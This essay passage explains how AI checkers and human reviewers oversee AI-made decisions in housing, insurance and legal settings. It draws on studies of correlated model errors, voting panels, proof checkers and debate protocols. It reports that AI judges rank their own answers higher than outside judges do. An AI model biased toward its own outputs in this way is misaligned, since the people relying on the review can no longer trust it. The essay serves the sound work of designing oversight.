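Adding a checker helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the housing system's 200 errors and misses 20. A person who catches half of all errors then reads everything the checker passed. The person catches ten of the remaining 20 errors if their misses are independent of the checker's, but none if they miss the same cases.

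The main difficulty is that the checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose 100 of the 200 errors come from misreading the refund clause, and the checker misreads it the same way. It will approve those 100 and catch 90 of the other 100.

| Checker | Errors it misses | Left if the person's misses are independent | Left if the misses overlap as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
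| Catches 90% of all errors | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Misreads the refund clause as the first model does | 110 | 55 | 100 |

A vendor could honestly advertise the second checker as 90% accurate if its test files contained no refunds.

Language models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Using another company's model as the checker therefore helps less than it seems to, and may help even less as models improve.

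Legal questions show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

The mathematics of panels explains why. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, gives a formula for how the variance of a panel's error shrinks as the panel grows. It implies that K checkers, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, average out their mistakes only as well as this number of independent ones:

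**K / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)**

With 15 checkers and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 1.9. In the study itself, the best panel of three judges was just 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

Models also tend to favour answers like their own. Kim, Garg and colleagues summarise *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes and that similarity biases AI judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a test on medical answers, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer did little to reduce this. A system is therefore a poor checker of its own refusals, even if nobody tells it that they are its own.

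People can supply some of the missing independence. On the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, in Jain and colleagues' study, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Having people judge those 280 sentences instead of the AI raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, and also showing them quotations raised it to 91.3%.

But a reviewer who reads the checker's report first may stop being independent. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but the narrower range is what one would expect if the critique had anchored the raters. An office could protect against this by having reviewers read some files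 before seeing the checker's findings.

### What a proof checker can settle

Machine checking can go furthest in mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof without having to understand or trust its author. With a proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic, regardless of how long or persuasive the proof is.

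In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours and that a computer had checked the proof. Mathematicians therefore didn't have to retrace the agents' work to know that the theorem was true.

People still have to read the theorem. A result about a fluid under an outside force is different from a result about a fluid with no such force, and a proof checker would accept a valid proof of either. They have to decide which one answers the question they meant to ask.

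Debate can come close to this standard when every step of an argument is checkable. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a game they call cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation. Bob either accepts it or points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with s simple steps, the judge needs to read at most:

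**log₂(s) + 3 bits**

Checking a calculation of about a million steps (2²⁰) requires 23 bits: 20 to identify the step Bob has chosen, and three for its two inputs and its output. If Alice has cheated, an honest Bob can always find a bad step. If she hasn't, any accusation he makes fails.

In the rent case, one model could classify the March payments and add them up. The other would point to the line that counts the refund, and the reviewer would compare that line with the clause. The theorem assumes the judge always gets the disputed step right, which is optimistic when the step depends on a rule. Participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues caught only 31% of such errors, though they had to find the errors themselves.

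A checker of this kind can't check a reason like "not medically necessary". Whether a patient needs a scan depends on how likely the scan is to change the treatment, what else the doctor could try, how much risk is acceptable and whether the record leaves anything out. Two competent doctors can agree on every fact and still disagree about the conclusion, and no fixed set of rules determines which of them has made an invalid step.

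An insurer can replace the question of whether a patient needs a test with one that a machine can answer, as Cigna did when its software compared procedure codes with a list of diagnoses. A proof checker could have correctly certified that Nick van Terheyden's blood test didn't match the list, but that would have had no bearing on whether he needed the test.

Many official decisions contain parts that simple software can check, even when it can't settle the whole:

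| Part of the decision | What software can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower last paid less than four years before the lawsuit | The time between the two dates | Whether the payment was for this debt |
| Income is above the $2,400 limit | The sum of the payments marked as counted | Whether each payment should count |
| The appeal arrived too late | Whether the date received is after the deadline | Whether illness excuses the delay |
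| The treatment was not medically necessary | Whether the letter quotes the record and policy accurately | Whether the patient needed the treatment |

An ordinary program that checks dates and sums doesn't share a language model's weaknesses, and it costs almost nothing to run on all 10,000 files. Agencies should use such programs before paying for a second language model. The programs still depend on correct inputs. If the first model labels the refund as wages, the refusal will be wrong even though the sum is correct.

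### The work that remains for people

Someone has to choose the standard the checker applies. In the housing office, this includes deciding whether refunds count as income and how many false alarms reviewers should accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. A checker told to look only for wrongful approvals would save the city money but leave every wrongly refused tenant without help. Software can show the likely effects of each choice, but the city council is accountable to voters for making it.

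People also have to audit the checker, by sampling the decisions it passed and planting errors it should catch. The planted errors should come from real appeals, because a language model that wrote them might leave out mistakes that all the models share. A good checker is harder to audit because few of the decisions it passes are wrong. The more precise critic described above passes 9,624 decisions a day, of which only 20 are wrong, so an auditor who reads 500 of them should expect to find about one error.

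Officials still have to hear the cases that can't be settled from the file. A tenant may explain, for example, that a $400 deposit was an undocumented cash loan from her sister. Two models could debate this for three rounds without adding any evidence, but an official can phone the sister, ask the tenant what the money was for, and decide whether to believe them.
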